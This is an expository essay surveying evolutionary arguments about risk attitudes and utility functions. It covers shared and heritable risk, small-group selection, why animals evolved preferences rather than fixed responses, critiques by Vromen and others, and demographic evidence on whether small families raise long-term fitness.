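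Suppose instead that everybody has 0.15 daughters a year in good spells and 0.05 in bad ones, and that the spells are long enough for the mix of ages to settle down. The population then grows by 6.05 per cent a year in good spells and 3.13 per cent in bad ones, with an average of 4.59 per cent. After a thousand years, a type with the steady birth rate would be about twelve times as numerous as this type. If each woman faced the same variation independently, this type would still grow by 4.84 per cent a year. Robson and Samuelson calculate that selection favours a coefficient of 0.66 for shared risk in this case, on the scale where 0 means indifference to risk and 1 means logarithmic utility. The coefficient approaches 1 as the delay lengthens.

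Robson and Samuelson prove that shared risk to the fertility of the young speeds up population growth when the shared changes are small and rare, while the same kind of risk to the fertility of the old slows it down. With constant birth and death rates, the dividing line between young and old is the average age of the population. The population grows faster in a good spell, which increases the share of young individuals. A good spell that raises the fertility of the young therefore benefits a growing part of the population, while one that raises the fertility of the old benefits a shrinking part.

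Shared changes in death rates at any age speed up growth, but here too the result depends on the steady alternative used for comparison. If the death rate alternates between 0.5 and 1.5, the chances of surviving one unit of time are 61 and 22 per cent, or 41 per cent on average. A steady rate of 1 gives only 37 per cent. When Robson and Samuelson instead vary the chance of survival around a fixed average, in an example with two ages, the variation slows growth.

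Assuming that extra income raises fertility but does not affect mortality, they predict that adults should seek shared risks to income when young and avoid them later. The stock market exposes all investors to the same risk, so older people might be expected to sell their shares. The evidence they cite is mixed. One study found that willingness to take risks declines with age, but did not look at shares separately. Another found that people did not gradually reduce the proportion of their savings held in shares as they aged, though some older people left the stock market altogether.

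Robatto and Szentes argued in an online appendix that shared risk is neutral whatever the age structure. Robson and Samuelson show that the two pairs calculate the same growth rate but compare it with different things. Robson and Samuelson compare a fluctuating income with its average across the possible conditions. Robatto and Szentes use an average that also depends on how many individuals of each age there are in each set of conditions, and the fluctuations change those numbers.

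Whichever average selection maximises, a utility function over one's own offspring can't always identify the risk that selection favours. A shared risk to income at the youngest ages speeds up growth, while an independent risk with the same odds leaves growth unchanged. The individual's own prospects are the same under both, so they can't determine which is better. Robson and Robalino conclude that selection usually, but not always, favours the independent risk. When every risk is shared and conditions change rarely, selection maximises the average of λ across conditions, which is the expected value of a curved utility function of the birth rate. When every risk is independent, the utility function is a straight line. Expected utility over one's own offspring fails for choices that combine the two kinds of risk.

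### Luck that runs in families

In all of these models, a newborn's luck is independent of its parents' luck. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, point out that children often inherit their parents' luck. For instance, a child may copy its mother's way of finding food and do well or badly for the same reason she did. Heller and Robson call this heritable risk, which persists from parent to child but is independent across families.

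A population grows faster when offspring inherit their parent's luck, but slower when all its members have the same luck at the same time. Suppose that an animal raises either three offspring or one, with equal probability. If each animal's number is drawn independently, a large population doubles in each generation and so quadruples in two. If each draw instead lasts for two generations, so that offspring inherit their parent's number, half the family lines multiply by 9 and half by 1. The population then multiplies by 5 over the two generations, or by about 2.24 per generation. If each draw lasts for ten generations, the figure rises to about 2.80. If the whole population shares a single new draw in each generation, it is only about 1.73 in the long run.

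Heller and Robson prove the result in continuous time, using Robatto and Szentes's model, in which shared and independent risks are otherwise equivalent. Each individual inherits its parent's birth rate and replaces it from time to time with a new random draw. The long-run growth rate is always higher than the average birth rate from a draw. It falls short of the best possible birth rate by at most the rate at which individuals redraw.

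In their example, the birth rate has a 10 per cent chance of being 5 per cent a year and is otherwise zero, and nobody dies. Under independent or shared risk, the population grows by 0.5 per cent a year, the average birth rate. By their formula, a population with heritable risk grows by 0.52 per cent a year if individuals redraw once a year on average, 1.6 per cent if they redraw every 20 years and 4.1 per cent if they redraw once a century. In the last case, about 82 per cent of the population has the high birth rate, although only a tenth of draws produce it, because individuals with the high rate have more descendants, who inherit it until they redraw.

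Natural selection can therefore favour long shots even when extra food brings diminishing returns. Let the birth rate be 1 per cent a year times the square root of the food supply, and let individuals redraw every 50 years on average. A type with one unit of food for certain grows by 1 per cent a year. Two gambles offer the same average amount of food:

- An even chance of two units or none gives a growth rate of 0.93 per cent, so selection favours refusing it.
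- A 1 per cent chance of 100 units, and otherwise none, gives a growth rate of 8.0 per cent, so selection favours taking it. If the luck were not inherited, the growth rate would be only 0.1 per cent.

Heller and Robson offer this to explain why people who avoid most risks still buy lottery tickets. The explanation requires that big wins in the past stayed in the family for a long time, and that people today respond to long shots as if that were still true.

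The same logic can lead an animal to stay where it was born. Heller and Robson describe a model by the biologists McNamara and Dall in which breeding sites are good or bad and sometimes change. More animals are born at good sites, so being born at a site is evidence that it is good. If an animal's other information is poor enough, the animal does best to ignore that information and stay.

Expected utility over one's own offspring fails when risk is heritable. Two gambles can give an individual the same chances of the same number of offspring but differ in how long the luck lasts. Offspring then differ in value, because a child that inherits good fortune will leave more descendants than one that does not. The continuity axiom also fails. In the example with 100 units, the type grows by at least 8 per cent a year for any nonzero chance of the prize, however small. So no chance of 100 units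 makes the gamble exactly as good as one unit for certain.

### Small groups

That last result requires an infinite population, in which somebody always wins. In a finite population, a very rare prize may never be won. Heller and Robson used simulations to study a less obvious problem. If members of a dynasty share their luck, for example because they live on the same land, one successful dynasty can come to make up most of the population. Nearly everyone then shares the same luck, so the heritable risk has become a shared risk.

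Each simulation started with 3,000 individuals in 300 dynasties. A dynasty's birth rate was either 2 per cent a year or zero, with equal probability, and the death rate was 1.4 per cent a year. An individual's birth rate could change when its dynasty drew a new rate or when the individual moved to another dynasty. These events had a combined rate of 2 per cent a year. For an infinite population, the theory predicts growth of 0.014 per cent a year. If everybody shared the same luck, the population would shrink by 0.4 per cent a year.

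The outcome depended on how often individuals moved. When they moved only a hundredth or a twentieth as often as dynasties drew again, a couple of dynasties came to contain most of the population. In the runs that Heller and Robson describe in detail, these populations grew for a couple of thousand years and then died out. When individuals moved a quarter as often as dynasties drew again, no dynasty contained more than about a tenth of the population, and growth stayed close to the prediction.

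Group size also matters when luck is neither shared nor inherited, because of Gillespie's penalty for variance in small populations. In one set of simulations, each individual inherits a number χ between 0 and 1 and gambles once in its life. It wins 1/χ with probability χ and otherwise gets nothing. Every gamble therefore has an average payoff of 1, but an individual with a χ of 0.01 has a 1% chance of getting 100 and a 99% chance of getting nothing. Individuals leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and population size stays constant. One per cent of offspring receive a new random χ.

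If variance had no effect on selection, the average χ would stay near 0.5. In populations of 100, it rose to an average of 0.69 over 1,000 runs after 950 generations, which means safer gambles had spread. Populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference for safety. By Gillespie's approximation, the variance penalty for an individual with a one in ten chance of winning is 9 per cent of its fitness in a population of 100, but less than a tenth of 1 per cent in a population of 10,000.

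Human ancestors belonged to populations far larger than 100, but may have lived in groups of around 150. The simulations therefore also included a population of 16,384 individuals divided into 128 groups of 128. Caution evolved as it would in a single small population, even when half of each group moved to other groups in every generation. But this result depends on the assumption that each group always has the same number of places and that individuals compete for them only within their group, so a group with a lucky gambler sends out no more migrants than any other. If successful groups could expand at the expense of others, big wins would count for more and the penalty for risk would be smaller.

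The stakes must also be high. The preference for safety faded when individuals received a guaranteed payoff on top of the gamble, or when they gambled many times in a lifetime so that good and bad luck averaged out. This may be why the earlier simulations, with a safe payoff of 10 and a risky one of 5 or 15, found only a slight advantage for safety. Risky contests over mates, for example, might meet the requirement, because they are rare and can decide whether an animal breeds at all.

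Robson and Samuelson doubt that small population size has done much to shape attitudes to independent risk. They argue that a population small enough for individual bad luck to threaten it with extinction is unlikely to stay that small for long without dying out. This is a good argument about extinction, but Gillespie's penalty arises from competition for a share of the next generation. If that competition is local, the penalty could persist indefinitely in small groups within a large, lasting population.

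The ranking of the gambles in these simulations is still consistent with maximising expected utility over one's own offspring. The gambles all have the same average, so ranking them by variance is equivalent to ranking them by the expected value of a concave function of the payoff. This function curves more sharply in smaller groups. The independence axiom fails only when the gambles differ in average as well as variance, and the failure is small unless the group is small.

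### When the outcome depends on other individuals

The gambles so far have been against nature, but an animal's success often depends on what other animals do, as when two of them dispute a piece of food. If the population is large and opponents meet at random, the opponent is just one more independent risk, such as a three in ten chance of meeting a fighter. Selection then favours the response with the most expected offspring. As fighters become more common, the probabilities change and a different response may become best, but selection still favours maximising expected utility, with an animal's own number of offspring as the utility.

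The claim that selection produces utility maximisers faces a more serious problem when neighbours are relatives. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, asked whether evolved individuals would then behave as if they were maximising anything. They modelled a population divided into local groups whose members interact, possibly in complicated ways over many moves. These interactions yield material payoffs, such as food, that affect survival and reproduction. A state of the population is uninvadable if no rare mutant can spread in it. In such a state, selection maximises invasion fitness, which measures how well a mutant gene's lineage does over many generations while it is still rare.

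Lehmann and colleagues found no simple, general goal that an individual could pursue to the same effect. Invasion fitness measures how well a gene spreads over generations, whereas an individual's goal usually concerns the results of its own actions. In a small group, a mutant's descendants may live together for a long time, so a choice made now affects who later carriers of the gene will live with.

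The answer is simpler when selection is weak, meaning that strategies differ only slightly in fitness. Individuals then behave as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their own and others' payoffs. Suppose an animal can get 4 units of food for itself and 4 for its neighbour, or 5 for itself and 1 for its neighbour. If it gives its neighbour's food a weight w, it should choose the first option when 4 + 4w exceeds 5 + w, or when w is above one third. Closer kinship raises w, and competition for the same places in the group lowers it.

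Lehmann and colleagues also describe this goal as a combination of self-interest, local rivalry and group interest. Group interest here is the payoff the group would get if everybody did as the individual does, and it fits awkwardly with expected utility. Suppose animals work in pairs that succeed only if one stands guard while the other forages. If everybody foraged, or everybody stood guard, every pair would fail, but if everybody tossed a coin to choose a role, half the pairs would succeed. An animal that gives weight to what would happen if all did the same can therefore strictly prefer tossing a coin to either role, which an expected-utility maximiser never does.

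When neighbours are relatives, expected utility over one's own offspring does not describe the behaviour that selection favours. Under weak selection, a utility function that includes others' payoffs can describe choices between given outcomes, but it cannot explain a strict preference for randomising. Under strong selection, the individual may not maximise any simple function.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015), Birch examined attempts to prove that selection maximises fitness and argued that they fail to establish a biologically significant principle. These attempts include the Formal Darwinism project, to which Grafen's work on relative offspring belongs. Birch suggests that biologists might do better to find principles that hold under stated conditions, and then show that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved, rather than look for a universal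 principle justified by theory alone. For human attitudes to risk, that would mean finding out how ancestral risks were shared, how long a family's luck lasted and whom people competed with.

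## Why would evolution give an animal preferences instead of fixed responses?

The theorems so far concern which choices spread through a population, not what happens inside an animal when it chooses. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett uses an example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny to show how simple that internal process may be. Sensitive hairs on a cockroach's body respond to gusts of air, and a gust sets the cockroach running. Predators cause enough of these gusts to make the response worthwhile, and the cockroach doesn't have to value anything. An animal made up entirely of such responses could still satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, if its responses together happened to produce the right choices.

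A fixed response works only while the same cue means the same thing. Moths that always flew towards light did well enough until people lit candles, which burned them. Economists have used this weakness to explain why selection would favour animals that value outcomes and find their own ways of getting them.

### Inherited values and local knowledge

Robson and Robalino compare natural selection to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager. The owner wants profit, but the manager knows far more about the daily business. The owner therefore leaves most decisions to the manager and designs a contract that makes profit worth pursuing. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and Robson and Robalino credit the game theorist Ken Binmore with applying it to evolution in 1994.

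When economists write that evolution "knows" that fat is nourishing, they mean that over many generations, animals with a taste for fat left more descendants, who inherited it. No animal could learn this from its own life. But an animal can see where the food is today, which changes too fast for selection to keep up. The comparison with a firm is imperfect, because an owner can only pay a manager, whereas selection can shape what an animal wants.

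Robson and Robalino make the argument precise with a model of foraging. An animal divides its time among several foods and chooses where to look for each. Each search yields one unit with a probability that depends on the food and the place. The animal searches so often that luck averages out, so its intake of a food is the share of time it spends on that food multiplied by the chance of success. Its rate of producing offspring is a function λ of its intake of all the foods. If the chances of success never changed, selection could fix how the animal divides its time and where it looks. If they change too fast for that but the animal can observe them, selection favours an animal that has λ as its utility function and makes these choices itself.

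Suppose that λ is the square root of the intake of nuts plus the square root of the intake of fish, so that a mixed diet is best. For many generations, a search for nuts has succeeded 60 per cent of the time on the hill, and a search for fish 30 per cent of the time in the stream. No other place has been as good. The best timetable gives two thirds of the time to nuts and one third to fish, and it produces about 0.95 offspring a year. Then conditions change. Nuts now succeed 20 per cent of the time on the hill and 30 per cent in the woods, and fish 10 per cent in the stream and 60 per cent in the lake. Three kinds of animal fare as follows:

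- An animal that keeps to the old timetable produces 0.55 offspring a year.
- An animal that sees the new chances but simply gathers as much food as it can spends all its time at the lake. It produces 0.77.
- An animal that sees the new chances and has λ as its utility function spends two thirds of its time on fish at the lake and one third on nuts in the woods. It produces 0.95 again.

The old timetable lacks local knowledge, and the animal at the lake lacks what its ancestors' lives could have supplied, a taste for variety.

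Robson adds that values may take fewer resources to store than instructions. An animal with a separate instruction for every pair of 100 foods would need 4,950 instructions, and a new food would add 100 more. With values, it would need 100 numbers and the ability to compare them, and a new food would add one number.

### Why the animal wants food and not offspring

Wanting only offspring would guide an animal poorly, even though selection favours animals that leave more of them. An animal has too few offspring to learn by trial and error which actions produce the most. In a population of constant size, an animal that reproduces asexually leaves only one on average.

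Robson and Robalino illustrate the problem with two options. Option A gives two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while option B gives two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An animal that doesn't know these probabilities tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more offspring. If they tie, it picks either one with equal probability. A produces more with probability 4/9, B produces more with probability 1/9, and they tie with probability 4/9. The animal therefore commits to B, the worse option, a third of the time.

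A type with an inherited preference for A never makes this mistake. Its members average 5/3 offspring, while the experimenters average 14/9 once they have committed to an option. If the two types start with equal numbers and these averages determine growth, the type with the preference is about four times as numerous after 20 generations. More trials would help the experimenters only slowly. After trying each option ten times, they would still choose wrongly 6.5 per cent of the time, and each would already have had about 30 offspring.

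However, an inherited preference for A is useless to descendants who never encounter A. The sources of food change, but the effect of food on reproduction changes much less, and an animal eats many thousands of times in its life. A taste for food therefore lets it judge new options quickly by a standard that natural selection has already tested on its ancestors. Robson compares this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not calculate to the end of a game and so scored positions by which pieces remained and where they stood.

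### Learning without probabilities

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers an animal that must choose repeatedly between two options with unknown odds (a two-armed bandit problem). Each choice yields some rate of consumption, which produces offspring at some expected rate. Robson proves that the animal needs only a simple rule to adapt to any odds if its utility function equals this expected rate of offspring.

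The animal considers the two options in turn and keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them, without ever estimating a probability. When the total passes a set threshold, it chooses the option that is ahead.

Suppose the earlier forager, whose expected number of offspring is the square root of its food, can choose between 5 units for certain and an even chance of 1 or 9. Each pair of trials adds 1.24 to the sure option's lead if the gamble yields 1 unit and subtracts 0.76 if it yields 9, so the lead grows by 0.24 per pair on average. With a threshold of 10, the animal commits to the wrong option less than 1 per cent of the time, after a little over 40 pairs of trials on average. If it lives long enough to make thousands of choices, it can use a higher threshold and make fewer mistakes without spending much of its life on trials.

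The same rule fails with the wrong utility function. An animal that counted units of food would add or subtract 4 with equal probability, so it would be as likely to commit to the gamble as to the sure option. If the sure option were 4.5 units, the animal would usually commit to the gamble, which averages 5 units, even though the gamble produces 2 expected offspring and the sure option produces 2.12.

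The other half of Robson's result is that any rule that leads to the best choice for *all* possible odds must have the same utility function implicit in its choices. The rule need not contain the function, but an observer who worked out a utility function from the animal's behaviour would find that it was the expected rate of offspring.

This result closes a gap left by the earlier theorems. An animal that always took the option with the better worst outcome could match the forager if its ancestors faced only one choice, but not if they faced every possible set of odds. No real lineage has faced them all, and the fewer kinds of gamble a lineage has met, the less we can infer from the result about its choices. The result also concerns expected offspring, so it does not cover risks that strike a whole population.

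Some animals handle problems of this kind well. Robson cites an experiment by John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor, in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate food to learn about both sources, and came within 5 per cent of the highest possible payoff.

### When the animal's beliefs are unreliable

Suppose an animal understood that reproduction was what counted, and had some idea of how its actions affected its chances of reproducing. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that the animal would still usually do better with a direct taste for food, because its beliefs would be faulty.

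In their model, an animal accepts or refuses an option such as a meal, and then succeeds if it lives long enough to reproduce. It gets imperfect signals about its chance of success if it accepts and if it refuses. It uses a single rule to turn all these signals into estimates, although some signals are more reliable than others. If the two chances are equal on average whenever the animal estimates that they are equal, the best utility function values only success. Otherwise, the animal does better if it also values eating itself.

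In one of their examples, an animal that goes without food always has a one in three chance of success. If it eats, its chance varies from one occasion to the next, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and it can judge this chance perfectly. But it can't judge its chance without food, so it guesses a random number between 0 and 1. If it cares only about success, it succeeds half the time. If it also values eating for its own sake, a third as much as success, it eats more often and succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time. With perfect knowledge of both chances, it would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time.

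A taste only has to correct what the animal misunderstands, so its best size does not depend on how valuable the action is. If an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, it needs no separate taste for courtship. The best size depends on the animal's errors in close decisions, not on its average error, because a small push changes only close decisions. Suppose that the true advantage of eating is always 0.1 plus half of what the animal believes it to be. When the animal believes that eating raises its chance of success by 0.6, the true figure is 0.4. If that is a typical meal, the animal usually overrates eating. But when it believes that eating would *lower* its chance by 0.2, eating makes no difference. The best inherited value for eating is therefore 0.2, even though the animal usually overrates eating already.

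Selection could in principle improve an animal's beliefs instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels think this is far harder. A mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, and if the animal then leaves more offspring, the taste spreads. To understand why carrots are good for it, however, the animal would need inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, prove that a utility function consisting of the number of offspring plus a separate term for the action can combine the two sources of information perfectly. Their proof assumes, among other things, that it is worth doing more of every action when conditions are better.

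For example, let x units of fatty food add sx − x²/2 to an animal's offspring, where s is larger when fat is more useful. The best amount to eat is then the expected value of s. Suppose that an animal using only local signs always expects s to be 2 lower than it would if it also had its ancestors' experience. An inherited taste that adds 2x to the animal's utility corrects this exactly. The animal eats 5 units when it expects s to be 3, and 6 units when it expects 4. In both cases, it eats more than the amount it expects would give it the most offspring.

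### Desires that depend on the menu

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that temptation depends on what is in front of us because our errors differ between situations. Suppose a hunter can judge fairly well whether today's hunt is too dangerous, but is a poor judge of whether to pass up a meal, because a famine may come next year even after years of plenty. If the hunter's taste for steak were fixed, a strong taste would send the hunter out on dangerous days, and a weak one would let the hunter leave a steak uneaten.

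Selection can avoid this dilemma by making an uneaten steak unpleasant to have nearby. When a steak is already there, the hunter is moved to eat it by both the pleasure of eating it and the discomfort of leaving it. Only the pleasure affects the decision to go hunting, so beliefs about danger have more influence on that decision. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that making preferences depend on what is present in this way is useful unless the same taste happens to correct the animal's errors in both situations.

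A familiar result is that a host puts the cashews away before dinner. The host would most like to have no cashews in sight, next to eat them, and least to see them and not eat them.

The hunter in this model still maximises expected utility, given the hunter's own beliefs, but only if "no steak" and "no steak with a steak on the table" count as different prizes. An observer who recorded only what people ate would see someone choose in advance to go without cashews and then eat them when they appeared. As with the tea and coffee, a theorist could abuse such distinctions to explain anything. The model limits this somewhat, because an alternative can change the prize only if it reliably stimulates the senses, as a sizzling steak does but one in a grocer's freezer does not.

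### Choices, neurons and pleasure

All these arguments describe what an animal with a certain utility function would do. They don't show whether that function is only a summary of the animal's choices, brain activity that causes those choices, or felt pleasure. Robson and Robalino argue that it is brain activity, based partly on an experiment with two monkeys.

For *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) offered monkeys choices between gambles on fruit juice and guaranteed amounts of it. They used these choices to construct a utility function for each monkey. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were larger, and the functions correctly predicted their choices among new gambles. The researchers also recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning.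 When juice came unexpectedly, these neurons responded in proportion to marginal utility, the extra utility that the juice added.

In the experiment, brain activity varied with the utility implied by the monkeys' choices, but that doesn't show that the activity drives choice. According to Robson and Robalino, Wolfram Schultz himself stresses dopamine's role in learning, while the neuroscientist Kent Berridge connects it with wanting.

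People with brain damage provide more direct evidence about causes. Robson describes a study by Antoine Bechara and colleagues in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks brought small gains and occasional moderate losses, and made money overall. The other two brought larger gains but occasional huge losses, and lost money overall. Healthy people began to avoid the losing decks before they could explain why, and their skin conductance showed a reaction against those decks. People with damage to one part of the frontal lobes had no such reaction, and kept drawing from the losing decks even after they understood why those decks were worse. Knowing the odds seems not to have been enough for them to choose well without some bodily or emotional response, as we would expect if choice depends on an inner process of valuation.

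The evidence for utility as pleasure is weaker. Researchers associate pleasure with the brain's opioid receptors, and Robson and Robalino cite a finding that eating releases the body's own opioids. But eating released them whether or not the meal tasted good, so the release can't simply measure enjoyment.

What people choose and what they enjoy can also differ. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, though the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be happier. They concluded that the utility on which people base decisions is distinct from the utility they later experience. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, argue that such a gap may be a solution to a problem of evolutionary design rather than a mistake. If so, feelings after the event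 are a poor guide to the function that an animal maximises when it chooses, which is the only function expected utility theory needs.

### Vromen's objections

Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, finds Robson's scenarios unconvincing because Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced anything like a two-armed bandit, or that they ever competed with creatures whose every choice was fixed. Showing that a flexible animal would beat an automaton does not establish that selection ever acted on a population containing both.

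Vromen also thinks Robson's simple rule is more demanding than it looks. The animal has to keep its running total through a long series of trials while attending to everything else in its life. Vromen suggests it is more plausible that our ancestors repeated a choice if it had just satisfied them and otherwise switched.

Vromen says that this easier rule does not reliably lead to the best choice. If the square-root forager is satisfied by any utility above 2, it will settle on the certain 5 units, which give it 2.24. If it needs more than 2.5, it will leave the sure option every time and stay with the gamble after every win, so it will spend two thirds of its time on the gamble. The forager has the right utility function in both cases. Vromen infers that Robson has really explained the advantage of being clever and has taken the utility function for granted.

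The inference is fair for the first half of Robson's result, since the function is useful only with a competent rule. The demand on memory seems less serious, because the running total is a single number and the great tits somehow came close to the best possible payoff.

Vromen's criticism of the second half is stronger. That half shows that a successful animal must choose *as if* it had a certain utility function, but an animal with entirely fixed behaviour could do that. The theorem therefore can't show that the animal has a utility function inside it. Robson needs the argument about changing conditions, or evidence from brains, to show that.

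Vromen asks why fixed instructions should cover every pair of foods separately. An inherited list of 100 foods, ranked from best to worst, would settle every choice between two of them with only 100 entries. This removes the storage saving that Robson attributes to a utility function, but the animal would still have one, because such a list is already a utility function for choices without risk. Vromen adds that comparing values takes effort every time, and that a full account would have to include the resources needed to encode the values and grow the brain that uses them.

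### A general currency or a set of specialised mechanisms

Vromen thinks Robson has overlooked an alternative, a mind made of many specialised mechanisms. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that our ancestors repeatedly faced several problems, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. They argue that if two problems have different best solutions, two specialised mechanisms will outperform a single general one. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues similarly propose that people rely on "fast and frugal heuristics", rules that use little information and suit particular environments.

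As evidence, Vromen cites experiments in which people often fail to apply a simple rule of logic but do much better when the same task involves catching someone cheating on a social agreement. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats. A set of such mechanisms can be flexible without any general ability to weigh options, because different circumstances activate different mechanisms. The mechanisms may also produce new desires as conditions change, in which case preferences would be their products and not a fixed starting point.

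Vromen accepts that specialised mechanisms may do badly in new situations, and that the benefits of a general ability could outweigh its disadvantages if such situations were common enough. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often our ancestors met problems that no inherited rule fitted, which neither side can establish by theoretical argument.

An animal with separate mechanisms for different choices may fail to maximise expected utility, because mechanisms that are each consistent may be inconsistent together. Suppose that an animal's feeding mechanism accepts a 1 per cent risk of death for a certain meal, while its mating mechanism refuses the same risk for a certain mate. When the animal can choose either one safely, it chooses the mate. No utility function fits all three choices. If the mate would also lead to more offspring than the meal, the animal would do better to take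 the risk for mates rather than meals.

In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), Spurrett argues that preferences evolved to handle trade-offs of this kind. Any action takes energy and time, may expose the animal to danger, and may bring food, water or a chance to mate. An animal can compare such different combinations of effects if its brain represents them on a common scale. Spurrett cites experiments by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover in which rats traded off sugar solution against electrical stimulation of the brain and responded sensibly when one option combined the two.

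An animal with a fixed order of priorities doesn't need to value its options on a common scale. Sea slugs, for instance, eat almost anything, but while laying eggs they release a hormone that suppresses feeding, so they avoid eating the eggs without needing to give them any value. But Spurrett points out that an animal that always put water before food would give up any amount of food for a drop of water. Even an animal that switches between modes, such as foraging and defending its territory, has to compare costs and benefits to decide when to switch.

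Spurrett doesn't claim that real animals carry out these comparisons fully. Storing and updating values takes resources, and no organism represents them completely and consistently. An animal might have detailed preferences about what to eat and still switch between foraging and other activities without consulting any preferences. Its choices among foods could then fit expected utility theory closely even if its choices between feeding and fleeing did not.

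## Do human preferences track reproductive success?

Selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but it gave them tastes for food, sex and status rather than a wish for descendants. When conditions change, these tastes can persist even if they no longer increase reproduction. Many people today have fewer children than they could afford, so their preferences don't seem to track reproductive success very well. Whether this undermines the evolutionary argument for expected utility depends on whether the argument assumes that people want what increases their fitness, or only that their preferences are consistent.

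### Adaptations without a common goal

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised reproduction in the past. A taste for sugar and fat did this when both were scarce, but it leads people to overeat now that chocolate is cheap and plentiful. This is environmental mismatch, in which current conditions differ from those that favoured the trait.

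Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms and enjoy sex whether or not it can lead to a child. His explanation is that animals learned from pleasure and pain for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. So when human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the food and sex they already enjoyed.

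Yudkowsky accepts that a creature could in principle care only about fitness, and eat only because it knew that food helped it reproduce. But selection makes small changes to what already exists, so it could not rebuild the whole system of rewards at once.

People use sweeteners and contraceptives because of what they want, not because they are trying to maximise their fitness and have false beliefs about how to do it. Someone who ate sweets only for nourishment would lose interest in a sweetener on learning that it contained no calories. Someone who wanted sex only to have children would lose interest in sex with a contraceptive on learning that it prevented conception. People buy these products *because* they know what they do.

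### Do small families have more descendants later?

Mace explains in *When not to have another baby* that maximising births is not the same as maximising reproductive success, and that a creature which bred as fast as possible would fail in the real world. Parents have limited time and resources, and children who get too little of either may die or have few children themselves. The essay *have we really forsaken natural selection* opens with the common accusation that if people cared about spreading their genes, an age as rich as ours would be full of fifty-child families. This does not follow, because having more children can leave parents with fewer descendants.

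*Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* reports that the average family in Finland shrank from 5.5 children in the 1760s to 2.2 by the 1970s. Part of this decline only offset lower child mortality, but the number of grandchildren fell too. According to *Grandmotherhood across the demographic transition*, Finnish women who first became grandmothers between the 1790s and the 1870s had 12 or 13 grandchildren on average, compared with seven or eight for those who did so from the 1900s onwards.

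Researchers have proposed two evolutionary explanations of small families. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan suggests that people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to limit their families to attain them, because wealth and status used to help children survive and reproduce. Now that nearly all children survive anyway, the same striving reduces reproduction. Others argue that having few children eventually produces more descendants than having many, because parents can give each child a better start and the advantage passes down the generations.

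In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested these explanations on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They had records of these people's parents and used population registers to trace all the descendants born by the end of 2009.

Small families did bring social success. People from families of one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher, and incomes a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families of seven or more. The benefits were greatest in families that already had high status. They were weaker in the next two generations, but mostly still present.

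However, having few children did not bring parents lasting reproductive success. Their grandchildren and great-grandchildren were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40 than those of parents with more children, and they did not have larger families.

Goodman and colleagues measured long-term fitness by estimating how many more children each living descendant would have, and multiplying this number by the descendant's relatedness to the person born in Uppsala. A young grandchild who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.4, because a grandchild shares a quarter of a grandparent's genes by descent. This measure rose in almost a straight line with the number of children a person had, and did not level off even in the largest families. The people born in Uppsala had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have given them the most descendants.

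The correlation between number of children and long-term fitness was 0.84, but this alone proves little, because nobody without children can have grandchildren. The straight line is better evidence, because it should bend downwards if people with larger families had fewer grandchildren per child. It could still understate how much an extra child reduces the number of grandchildren per child if the healthiest parents, or those with the most help from relatives, chose to have the most children. Goodman and colleagues found the same straight line among people born to high-status and to low-status parents, so differences in family background are unlikely to explain all of it.

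In other populations, having many siblings was more clearly harmful. Lynch (2016), in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, used two centuries of genealogical records and found that each additional sibling shortened a person's life on average and lowered that person's fitness. Parents could still have had more grandchildren by having more children. Three children with two children each produce six grandchildren, while five with an average of 1.5 each produce seven and a half. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found that in Finland before industrialisation, extra births added less and less to the fitness of landless mothers, but found no such decline among landowners. Limiting births may therefore have reduced poor families' fitness only slightly in the past. This explanation fits modern societies poorly, because the rich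 limit their families too.

Small families also make it more likely that a family line dies out. Kolk and Skirbekk (2022) followed the families of 5,850 people born in the Skellefteå region of northern Sweden between 1885 and 1899. By 2007, 48 per cent had no living descendants, and the risk was highest for those who had few children. If each child's line has an independent 30 per cent chance of dying out, a parent of four has a less than 1 per cent chance of ending up without descendants, compared with 30 per cent for a parent of one.

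Even large families often die out. Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, reports on a study of people from two villages in the period from 1575 to 1735. By 1990, almost three quarters of them had no descendants left in the villages, though some may have had descendants elsewhere. Their number of children predicted their later genetic contribution fairly well, but their number of grandchildren predicted it better.

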